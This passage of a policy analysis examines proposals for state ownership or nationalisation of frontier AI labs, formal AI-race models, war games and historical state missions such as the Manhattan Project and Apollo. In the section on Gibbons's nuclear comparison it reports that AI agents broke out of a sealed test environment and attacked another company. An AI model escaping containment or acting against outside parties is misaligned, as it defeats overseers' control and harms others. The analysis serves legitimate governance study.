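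DeHaven's main objection is the conflict of interest in regulating companies that the government partly owns. That conflict grows with the size of the stake. A safety rule that reduced the value of all AI companies by 10% would cost Sanders's fund $700 billion and each American about $100 a year in payouts. The same rule would reduce the payment from a 5% stake in one company by less than a dollar. A large dividend would therefore give voters, as well as officials, a reason to oppose strict rules.

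Kalash's limits on voting would not remove this interest, since a shareholder without votes still gains when profits rise. They would do more to reduce the opposite danger, that the government would control the companies too closely. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Sanders's plan for this reason, warning that fusing corporations with government could lead to a Chinese-style social credit system. With half the votes in every major AI company, a president who controlled the commission could influence what AI systems tell most Americans.

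The bill does contain protections. The commission would publish its votes every quarter, its members could not own AI shares, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The Trump administration has challenged similar limits on dismissal in court. The bill also forbids the commission to coordinate the conduct of competing companies, which matters because an owner of half of each competitor would gain little from a price war between them. Norway avoids many of these problems by investing abroad, in companies it doesn't regulate, but the United States could not do that and also own its domestic AI industry.

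The US government's present holdings have fewer protections. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals and quotes an analyst who says Washington has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". Trump also personally owns tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, and he has considered having the government take a stake in the company. The White House told CBS News that outside institutions manage his investments independently.

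### Whether a stake is a bailout

Lichtenberg calls a government stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars "a bailout in a blazer". OpenAI's documents reportedly projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, but by June Anthropic expected its first profitable quarter.

The objection is right if the government buys new shares. Paying OpenAI $50 billion for them could cover more than three years of losses at that rate. But the company would receive no public money for shares it gave away or surrendered as a tax. Sanders therefore told AP in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) that the public could not lose even if the bubble burst.

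He is right that taxpayers would lose no money they had put in, but they could lose payments they had come to rely on. Share prices can fall quickly. Mint reported that the government's Intel holding dropped from as much as $61 billion to about $41 billion within weeks. If a similar fall threatened a dividend that millions of households expected, Congress would be under pressure to rescue the companies. The bill's ban on bailouts covers only money in the fund, so Congress could use other money.

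Kalash also wants a rule against automatic rescue, and a later government could break that too. His more practical suggestion is to make failure less disruptive. Companies that receive public support would have to keep essential public services running if they became insolvent, and deposit safety documents and key parts of their models with a third party in advance. A benefits agency could then keep paying people while the courts sold the company that had supplied its software.

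## Models and war games of AI races

One argument for merging frontier laboratories under the state is that a laboratory with no competitors has no reason to skip safety tests. Economists and political scientists examine this argument with formal models. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

### A race between two teams, then five

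Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) sets out a short model, still cited, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

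A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is large, a team gains little by neglecting safety.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that considers reducing its safety by a small amount *ε* would reason as follows:

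1. The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*.
3. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*.
4. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, it does not cut at all.

When *µ* and *e* both equal 1, two teams each choose *s* = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose *s* = 1/5, and the risk is 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous, but it gains just as much from being faster.

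The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for better-informed teams give the other risks in this table, all with *µ* = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every case modelled, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a reason to take risks. But at the lower level of enmity between teams, it is safer for them to know everyone's capabilities than only their own, since a leader who can see that it is well ahead has less reason to take risks. The model therefore doesn't settle whether a state project should hide its progress from rivals.

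Having fewer teams isn't always safer either. If *µ* is 5, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

In the model, a single team would choose complete safety, but this follows almost directly from the assumptions, so it supports a centralised project less than it seems to. The model assumes that the only drawback of precautions is that they slow the team relative to its rivals, that the team knows how to make its AI safe, and that nobody sets it a deadline. It would not fit a government that wanted results before an election, or one whose engineers did not know how to control the system.

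### Merger, common rules and a careful state laboratory

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that choose how much of their compute to use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy the future income of all of them, but the leader has the best chance of winning a large commercial prize. The table shows how long the laboratories take to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

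| Arrangement | Months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| One speed rule for all | 69 | 6% |
| One speed rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |

A laboratory in this model accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. *N* is the number of laboratories, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which reflects the loss from waiting. *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake, and *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the prize. For three laboratories, the threshold is about 0.083. A rule that slows all laboratories equally has a threshold of only *r*, or 0.0025, because no laboratory falls behind the others.

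With one laboratory the formula also reduces to *r*. In the model, merging all the laboratories therefore has the same effect as binding them to a common speed limit, whoever owns them. A state could get the whole benefit as a regulator if it could enforce the limit. Rules about safety effort alone achieve less. When Gan raises the share of compute that every laboratory must spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only from 75% to 54%, because the laboratories respond by racing faster.

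The order of the rows is more credible than the numbers. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios. Gan sets *κ* so that three laboratories move at the assumed speed. Under the common rule, those laboratories would spend 0.06% of their compute on capability research, which is nearly a halt. The model also leaves out foreign developers. If they were a year behind and the government would not let them overtake, the last row would apply and most of the gain in safety would disappear.

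Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed and less into safety. When the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they race even though each expects to be worse off if anyone reaches AGI. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from another firm's disaster, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on risk also depends on the number of firms. The University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) reports that extra resources may make a small industry safer because firms can then invest in both speed and safety. On this model, a government that subsidised compute would do better to limit the number of recipients first.

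The state could also leave the private laboratories alone and add a careful one of its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such "cautious public entry" helps in some circumstances, because private competitors may respond by slowing down. Gan finds that a single restrained laboratory achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. With three laboratories in nearly equal positions, slight restraint by one makes the others speed up if the prize is worth less than three times what each would keep without it. The case for a careful state laboratory therefore depends on how much of the industry's value goes to the winner, which nobody yet knows.

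Competition can make firms release AI too late as well as too early. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a firm may rush to release AI before its rivals, but may also wait to learn from their experiments rather than run its own. A merger would remove both distortions, but only preventing early release is a safety argument for merging.

### Why a merger at home may not reduce the race abroad

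A national merger reduces the number of teams but may increase the enmity between those that remain. In the simplest version of *Racing to the Precipice*, safety depends on the number of teams (*n*) multiplied by their enmity (*e*). Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 and two national projects with an enmity of 1 both give *en* = 2. With *µ* = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% in both cases. If the companies' enmity had been only 0.3, the merger would have raised the risk from 33% to 50%.

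Nobody has measured enmity on this scale, but governments seem to care more than companies about who wins. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was speaking about military AI in general, not a merged laboratory, though his department would probably be one of its main customers. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under a US national project and medium under today's light regulation. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both. On these ratings, a merger could raise the risk of war and still leave a high risk of losing control.

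The effect also depends on how far behind the rival is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that can deploy a dangerous technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is close behind will deploy it early, because that is its only chance of winning. In that case, the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up. A merger that gave the United States a small lead over China could therefore be more dangerous than a tie, while a very large lead might be safer than either.

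People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Because the game was simplified, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a race between governments.

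*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how the leader in a race might persuade a laggard to give up one dangerous technology in exchange for other discoveries. Such a pact needs no outside enforcer, because each side loses the benefits if it cheats. But when the rewards of winning are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too wide nor too narrow. A merger changes that gap, so it could make such a pact possible or impossible.

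Supporters of a national project can reply that China will race whatever the United States does. That would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing regardless of the other's choice, although both would prefer that neither did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2025 RAND model that treats the race this way, and adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise, arguing that racing makes the opponent more likely to race and increases the chance of disasters that harm both countries, so it may not be in either one's interests.

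*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the beliefs that would justify a race also make it self-defeating. If both sides believe superintelligence would bring decisive military power, neither can safely let the other finish building it, so both have a strong reason to agree not to start. The proposed agreement depends on inspectors being able to distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That is hard with private laboratories whose models are used by both businesses and armies, but a single government project at a secure site would be easier to identify. Merging the laboratories into one project might therefore make an agreement easier to verify while also making the rivalry worse.

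### War games

In a war game, people play the roles that a modeller would describe with equations, and they may think of moves the modeller missed. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. A session usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams, representing two governments and two technology companies.

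In every turn, each team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its researchers among possible advances in AI, without knowing what the others are choosing. A team can keep its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. The final stage is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds it, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

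In most games, governments raced by funding companies, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. In "a large minority" of games, the states competed directly, which often required nationalisation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact count, and they use "nationalisation" for public-private partnerships as well as full takeovers. Takeovers were easier for the Chinese team, while partnerships were easier for the American team.

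Government control helped players cooperate, which they usually did only through this kind of intervention from above, but it did not end the international race. The teams tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc, steal each other's research, and reach transformative AI at about the same time. The losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying it. Last-minute negotiations usually failed, and teams that reached an agreement often broke it. One company, for example, signed a treaty to stop advancing the frontier until the safety research was complete, then continued in secret.

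Games in which both governments left AI to companies were not reliably peaceful either. The American companies tended to pull ahead and neglect safety, and China sometimes responded with violence. This gives some support to Harris and Harris's view that a private laboratory could provoke China as much as a state one. The best results came when the players recognised the danger early, built trust over several game years and agreed on a treaty with strict verification.

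Some of these patterns came from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments react too slowly partly reflects that assumption. Facilitators also differed in how they handled the nationalisation of a company. Three of the facilitators helped to design the game and wrote the report. Only 17 of the 43 games had completed record forms. Many players worked in AI or were training to do so, and all five conference sessions took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members worry about AI more than most people do.

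Other exercises have contributed to published scenarios. The AI Futures Project held about 25 before publishing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which competition ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Exercises also informed its *Plan A*, which proposes a US-Chinese deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project chose what governments would do in both scenarios, so a government takeover in either text does not show what players did in the exercises. RAND has run exercises in which participants play the president's senior security advisers during an AI crisis. These can test how officials might respond to an emergency, but they reveal less about whether a government would take over the laboratories beforehand.

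A record of how often players nationalised a company shows what people with their interests chose under the game's rules, without voters, courts or soldiers who might refuse an order. Even a perfect record would not give the probability that a real government will nationalise one. The *Intelligence Rising* facilitators noticed that American players struggled even to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, and no one there had ever had to play Xi Jinping with his actual information and fears.

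## How earlier state missions were run and how far AI resembles them

Real state programmes have had to deal with voters, legislators and disobedient scientists, which a war game leaves out. Seven such programmes come up often in arguments about AI. The two most famous are Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Strategic Computing Initiative of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to build AI in the 1980s. Operation Warp Speed bought Covid-19 vaccines in advance from private firms. CERN and Intelsat let several states share a laboratory and a satellite network, respectively.

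| Programme | Goal or test of success | Knowledge and secrecy | Legislative control | Role of private firms | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | A working atomic bomb | Government-owned; very secret | A few leaders knew and hid the money | Built and ran plants under contract | A civilian commission took over |
| Apollo, 1961–72 | A person on the Moon and safely back before 1970 | NASA had first claim on contractors' inventions; mostly public | Open votes every year | Built most of the hardware | Politicians cut it back after it succeeded |
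| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Computers that reason, with targets for their speed | Mostly published | Yearly ministry budget | Lent researchers and built prototypes | The ministry stopped and gave the software away |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Three military systems with machine intelligence | Mostly published, except some military work | Yearly defence budget | Worked under contract, alongside universities | DARPA moved the money to faster computers |
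| Warp Speed, 2020–21 | 300 million vaccine doses, the first by January 2021 | Firms kept most rights; many contract terms stayed secret | Emergency money with few conditions | Developed and made the vaccines | A new administration absorbed it |
| CERN, since 1954 | Discoveries in physics; no end point | Published, as its treaty requires | Members' parliaments pay | Supply equipment | Still running |
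| Intelsat, 1964–2001 | A working global satellite service | Members could use its inventions | Governments set the terms by treaty | Built the satellites; one US company managed the system at first | Members turned it into a private company |

The seven cases are useful for showing who made the decisions and what happened when a programme's original purpose changed or disappeared, but they are too few to show what usually happens to state missions. It is also impossible to know how the 1940s would have gone without the bomb project. Ord (2022), a philosopher who studied the making of the bomb for lessons about AI, writes that even a very similar project might turn out differently.

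### The Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt approved full-scale production plants on 28 December 1942. Nobody yet knew which method would make enough material for a bomb, so the government paid for several at once, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Army ran the project much like a large construction company, buying land, awarding contracts and building housing, but it also put hundreds of millions of dollars into untried processes in complete secrecy.

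Private firms did much of the work but had little say over its purpose. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and left the patents to the government. The government therefore held all five decision rights.

During the Manhattan Project, the Army tried to tell each worker only what the job required. But the rapid hiring and construction that the project needed also weakened its security, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Spies at Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. For much of the war, the Soviet government knew more about the bomb than the US Congress did, and in 1949 it tested a close copy of the plutonium design.

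At first officials paid for the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had voted to the Army engineers or for "expediting production", a heading vague enough to cover almost anything. By 1944 they needed more, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the science administrator Vannevar Bush went to the leaders of the House, and later the Senate. Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who investigated the episode, explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that the leaders put $800 million under the same heading in that year's military spending bill. Only seven or eight legislators knew. One senator learned of the secret meeting by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody asked about the item.

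Accounts differ on how much the leaders themselves knew. Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) cites General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and others for the claim that the leaders gave the War Department a blank cheque and "remained completely in the dark". But Senator Elmer Thomas, who attended one of the meetings, wrote in his memoir that officials described a bomb of enormous power, and that he had never heard the word "fission" before. The leaders probably knew what they were paying for, but could not judge whether it would work or what it should cost.

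The project's some 120,000 employees were harder to hide than its spending. In a February memorandum to Stimson, Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, reported "growing restlessness and impatience" among members of Congress, who had heard rumours of waste and could learn nothing officially. He had told one House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, but had declined to answer several other questions. Representative Albert Engel, a Republican who liked to inspect military sites himself, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project either. He advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, and to consider a tour for four legislators who had proved discreet.

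Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime waste wanted to visit Hanford. The War Department refused, and Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Truman learned what the project was only after he became president in April 1945.

This arrangement can be defended on the grounds that Congress had declared war, the public supported it, and leaders chosen by their fellow legislators agreed to keep the secret. But the secrecy meant that hardly anyone could object when the project's original purpose disappeared. The scientists who first urged it on Roosevelt feared a German bomb. Germany had given up on a crash programme in 1942, and by the end of 1944 an Allied intelligence team had strong evidence of this. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that there was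 no German bomb to deter. Almost nobody followed him, and Congress never debated whether to finish the weapon for use against Japan.

### The Atomic Energy Act and civilian control

After Hiroshima, Congress had to decide who should take over the project. The War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers hold the leading posts. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Congress instead passed a bill by Senator Brien McMahon, which Truman signed in August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act.

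The Act transferred the laboratories, plants and bombs to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. Military officers could still give their views through a liaison committee. The Commission also had to keep a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed". Within about two years, Congress had moved from relying on a few leaders who kept the secret to having a standing committee with its own staff and a legal right to information.

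The public had little control over the civilian-run programme. The Act made the government the only lawful owner of bomb material and of nearly all the plants that could make it. Information about designing or making atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen with no government contract. In 1947 Commission officials decided to withhold documents on human radiation experiments if the documents might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. In October 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the bomb's development three months later, after a debate in which voters had almost no part.

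The Commission also had a conflict of interest, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear energy. The conflict grew after 1954, when a new law let private companies own reactors. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and created a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That correction took almost three decades, even with a strong oversight committee, partly because the committee's members had become enthusiasts for nuclear power.

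### Apollo

The fear that led to Apollo was about as vague as the present fear of losing the lead in AI. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into orbit in 1961. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of the programme's official goals was "preeminence in space", and nobody could have said when the United States had achieved it. The Moon landing gave the programme a definite goal. The public would be able to see on television whether NASA had succeeded, and American engineers thought they could get there first because both countries would need a much larger rocket than either had.

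Congress voted publicly on Apollo's funding every year and could investigate the programme's failures. After a fire killed three astronauts during a test in January 1967, Senate hearings revealed a critical review of the main spacecraft contractor that NASA had not shared with Congress. NASA employed enough engineers to check its contractors' work, and the law gave it first claim on the contractors' inventions, though it often waived this right.

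The Soviet government ran its lunar programme in secret. Its giant rocket failed on all four launches, and officials denied until the late 1980s that there had been a race. The secrecy spared the leadership a public defeat, but it also gave Soviet citizens no chance to say whether the attempt was worth making.

Americans could say publicly whether Apollo was worth its cost, and many said it was not. When Gallup asked in May 1961 whether the country should spend $40 billion to send a man to the Moon, 58% said no and 33% said yes. The historian Roger Launius collected polls from the whole decade and found that a majority considered Apollo worth its cost only around the landing in July 1969. The day before Apollo 11 launched, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led poor families to the launch site in protest. NASA's head, Thomas Paine, met them and said he would cancel the launch if that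 could end poverty.

Apollo's authority therefore came from elections and yearly votes in Congress, and it did not need majority public support. The same votes let politicians shrink it. Its funding peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, and NASA later cancelled the last three planned missions. A state AI programme could likewise be legitimate without being popular, but its leaders would have to accept that Congress might cut it before they thought the work was done.

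### Two state AI missions that missed their aims

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build computers that would reason with stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. Eight electronics companies lent researchers to a central institute. The institute committed to logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows, and to special computers with many processors working in parallel. The machines became roughly as fast as planned, but by then ordinary computers had improved so much that few customers wanted a special one. Logic programming had also turned out to be a poor way to handle language and images.

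Fear of the Japanese project helped DARPA win money from Congress for Strategic Computing in 1983. DARPA promised the Army a vehicle that drove itself, the Air Force an assistant for fighter pilots and the Navy a system for managing battles. Each application needed chips, computer designs and AI software to improve on schedule. The hardware improved, but the software could not do what the applications required. The vehicle could follow a road, but only slowly. From the late 1980s DARPA moved the money towards faster computers, and Strategic Computing gradually ended without anyone announcing that it had failed.

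Both projects had money, official support and willing firms, and both relied on AI methods that later research overtook. The mistake did fairly little damage because neither government had stopped anyone else from trying other methods. Researchers elsewhere kept working on neural networks, the technique behind today's models. But if a centralised project absorbed its competitors and its directors chose the wrong method, the country might have nobody left working on the right one.

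### Advance purchase and shared ownership

Operation Warp Speed relied on firms that already had the skills to make vaccines. The US government backed several companies with different vaccine techniques and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. It also paid some companies for trials and factories, while Pfizer accepted only an order for finished doses. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020. The companies had delivered about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, far below the target, but they delivered hundreds of millions more that year. Officials signed some of the largest contracts through an intermediary, so the public and Congress could see less of the terms.

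The economist Sebastien Laye proposed a similar scheme in the Washington Examiner article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). The government would define the goal, set the tests, fund a few long shots, coordinate compute and protect the firms from spies. Laye's goal was an automated researcher that could do ten years of AI research in one, and he was certain the scheme would produce it within a year.

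Warp Speed had a great advantage over this proposal because a clinical trial can show whether a vaccine protects people, and most doctors accept the result. No test of an automated AI researcher is as widely accepted. Advance orders also achieve most when ordinary customers cannot pay for a product. According to Statecraft, an earlier advance-order scheme for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries led to three vaccines and the immunisation of more than 150 million children. AI companies are already racing to automate their own research and need little encouragement. A government would get more from ordering something they undersupply, such as a data centre that professional attackers had tried and failed to steal from.

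CERN and Intelsat divided power among states in different ways. Each full member of CERN has one vote on most matters, although richer countries pay more. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Intelsat allotted votes according to investment, and the American company Comsat began with about 61% of the votes and also managed the system. Other members resented this, and a later agreement limited any single member to 40%.

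States accept equal votes more easily in a laboratory whose results no member could use against another. A shared frontier AI laboratory would have to keep its weights secret and decide who could use the models militarily, and CERN's convention removed both problems. Intelsat is the more realistic model for an American-led partnership, and its history suggests that allies would spend the first decade trying to reduce the American share.

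### Where AI differs

Advocates of a national AI programme usually want to repeat the success of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) called for government-owned data centres, cut off from outside networks, where companies would have to train and test their riskiest models. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer Apollo. They argue that a secret military project would concentrate power, provoke China and destroy public trust, much as the association with bombs damaged nuclear power.

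Neither version has an end point. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how other states treat the country. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) point out in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the value of AI instead increases by degrees. A government could choose a milestone such as Laye's automated researcher, but reaching it would speed up the race and give nobody a reason to stop.

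Chessen and Martell's programme would spread AI through schools, clinics and small businesses, fund neglected research methods, pay for safety work, collect national data, expand electricity supply and conduct diplomacy with China. All of this may be worth doing, but the programme resembles Apollo only in its openness and size, because Congress could never establish that it had succeeded as a whole.

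Federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis is a closer precedent for AI. The Congressional Research Service compared it with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Officials wanted energy that was varied, clean and profitable, and these aims often conflicted. The government was the customer for bombs and Moon rockets, but the new energy technologies had to attract private buyers. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up to support large projects that industry considered too risky, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell and political support collapsed. Most AI products also have to satisfy private buyers, so a state developer could meet every technical target and still produce models that few people use.

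Private companies also have the skills and the money, the difference recent critics stress most. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two undertakings "polar opposites" because the government started and oversaw the bomb project. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) observed that AI development was already spread across tens of firms and countries. In 2023 the Foundation for American Innovation could still argue that the government had more money to spend, since GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train and the Manhattan Project $24 billion in modern dollars. But Harris and Harris put the largest cloud companies' infrastructure spending in 2025 alone at $300 billion, more than twelve times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

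Private firms also did much of the work on the Manhattan Project and Apollo, so their involvement in AI is not in itself an objection. But AI companies have more bargaining power. The government was the only customer for DuPont's plutonium and for lunar landers, whereas an AI company that dislikes the government's terms can sell to banks and hospitals instead. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Halting AI development might, so cancelling an AI programme would be harder for a government than shrinking Apollo was for Congress.

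AI's civilian uses make the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 hard to copy. Congress could declare atomic information secret when hardly anyone outside the government had a use for it, and it still had to loosen the law within eight years to let companies build reactors. A similar rule for AI would cover methods that companies and universities worldwide already know. The Act's civilian commission and well-informed congressional committee would be easier to copy for AI than its state monopoly.

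### The dispute over nuclear analogies

In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Gibbons (2026) examines what people miss when they make such comparisons. She accepts that the comparisons draw attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. Only the US president can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of a few companies decide when to release models that might harm millions. But, like Aschenbrenner, she thinks presidents face stronger restraints than company heads. Congress can impeach a president and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while she sees few consequences for companies that depart from their stated missions.

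Gibbons's other main contrast concerns surety, the Pentagon's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Nuclear states guard every warhead, while AI companies make money by distributing their products as widely and quickly as they can. Unlike a warhead, an AI system can also escape through its own actions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment that was supposed to be sealed and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Gibbons concludes that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they need the same surety as nuclear weapons, but she doubts this is possible. She wants binding rules for every developer, stricter test environments and, perhaps, delayed releases.

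She also recalls that Albert Einstein came to regret signing the 1939 letter that warned Roosevelt of a possible German bomb. This may be the most useful part of the history for AI policy, because the letter was reasonable when he signed it, but the project it encouraged had no procedure for checking whether the German threat was still real.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), published a year before Gibbons's article, is the best reply to critics of the analogy. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She agrees that the technologies differ greatly, but found that most uses of the history do not depend on close similarity. Researchers can adapt concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence. The history also shows that governments have seriously considered radical plans, such as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for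 an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. It provides warnings too, some of which come from the differences between the technologies. For instance, if inspectors can count uranium but not copies of a model, a treaty on AI may have to control chips instead.

Two of the warnings she collected apply directly to a state AI programme. Citing the Soviet spying, Ord argues that even a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos would keep only a short lead, so its staff could not safely leave their research on controlling AI until the end. Other researchers conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American advantage. China could well react the same way to Belfield's allied partnership, in which the United States would keep the greatest access and benefit.

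Hatz's reply is a good defence of studying nuclear history, and Gibbons's own article supports it, since she learns a good deal from comparing warheads with models. The reply gives much less support to the proposal for a Manhattan Project for AI, which would copy the organisation as well as apply the lessons. Hatz sees a benefit in the way the history makes radical ideas discussable, but those ideas could include a secret crash programme as easily as international control. The legal scholar Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds a similarity that matters more than the organisation. AI developers' reasons for continuing sound to him like those the bomb's builders gave for continuing with something they knew was dangerous. He therefore thinks superintelligence will very likely be built if it is technically possible.

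### Whether missions are a good way to make policy

The economist Mariana Mazzucato makes the best-known modern case for missions in *Mission Economy* (2021). She argues that governments create and shape markets as well as fix market failures. She thinks they should set a bold goal with a clear target and a deadline, then let many firms and agencies find ways to reach it. She admires NASA for paying for results and for keeping engineers who could tell a sound bid from one that was only well presented. She also wants the public to share in the profits when it bears the financial risk.

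Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a country that could reach the Moon could not give poor children in its cities a decent education. He thought the two problems were of different kinds, so more money and better managers would not be enough. Engineers understood the physics of a Moon landing and agreed on what would count as success, and hardly anyone else had to change their behaviour. People disagree about what schools are for, nobody knows how to improve them reliably, and teachers, parents and officials all have interests to protect.

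Nelson later worked with David Mowery and Ben Martin to apply similar reasoning to climate policy. In a 2010 passage quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?*, they too stressed that the Manhattan and Apollo projects had to satisfy only the government.

Mazzucato accepts much of this. She says that social missions are harder than Apollo and need new rules, political argument and the involvement of citizens. Her later critics object to the method itself. *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), by Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi, argues that officials cannot know which technologies people will want, and that admirers of the state remember only its successes. A 2024 collection edited by Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula adds that missions attract firms looking for subsidies and that politicians are reluctant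 to end the ones that fail. Both sides rely heavily on cases they have chosen. DARPA's research, for example, led to the Internet but also produced the self-driving vehicle that could barely follow a road.

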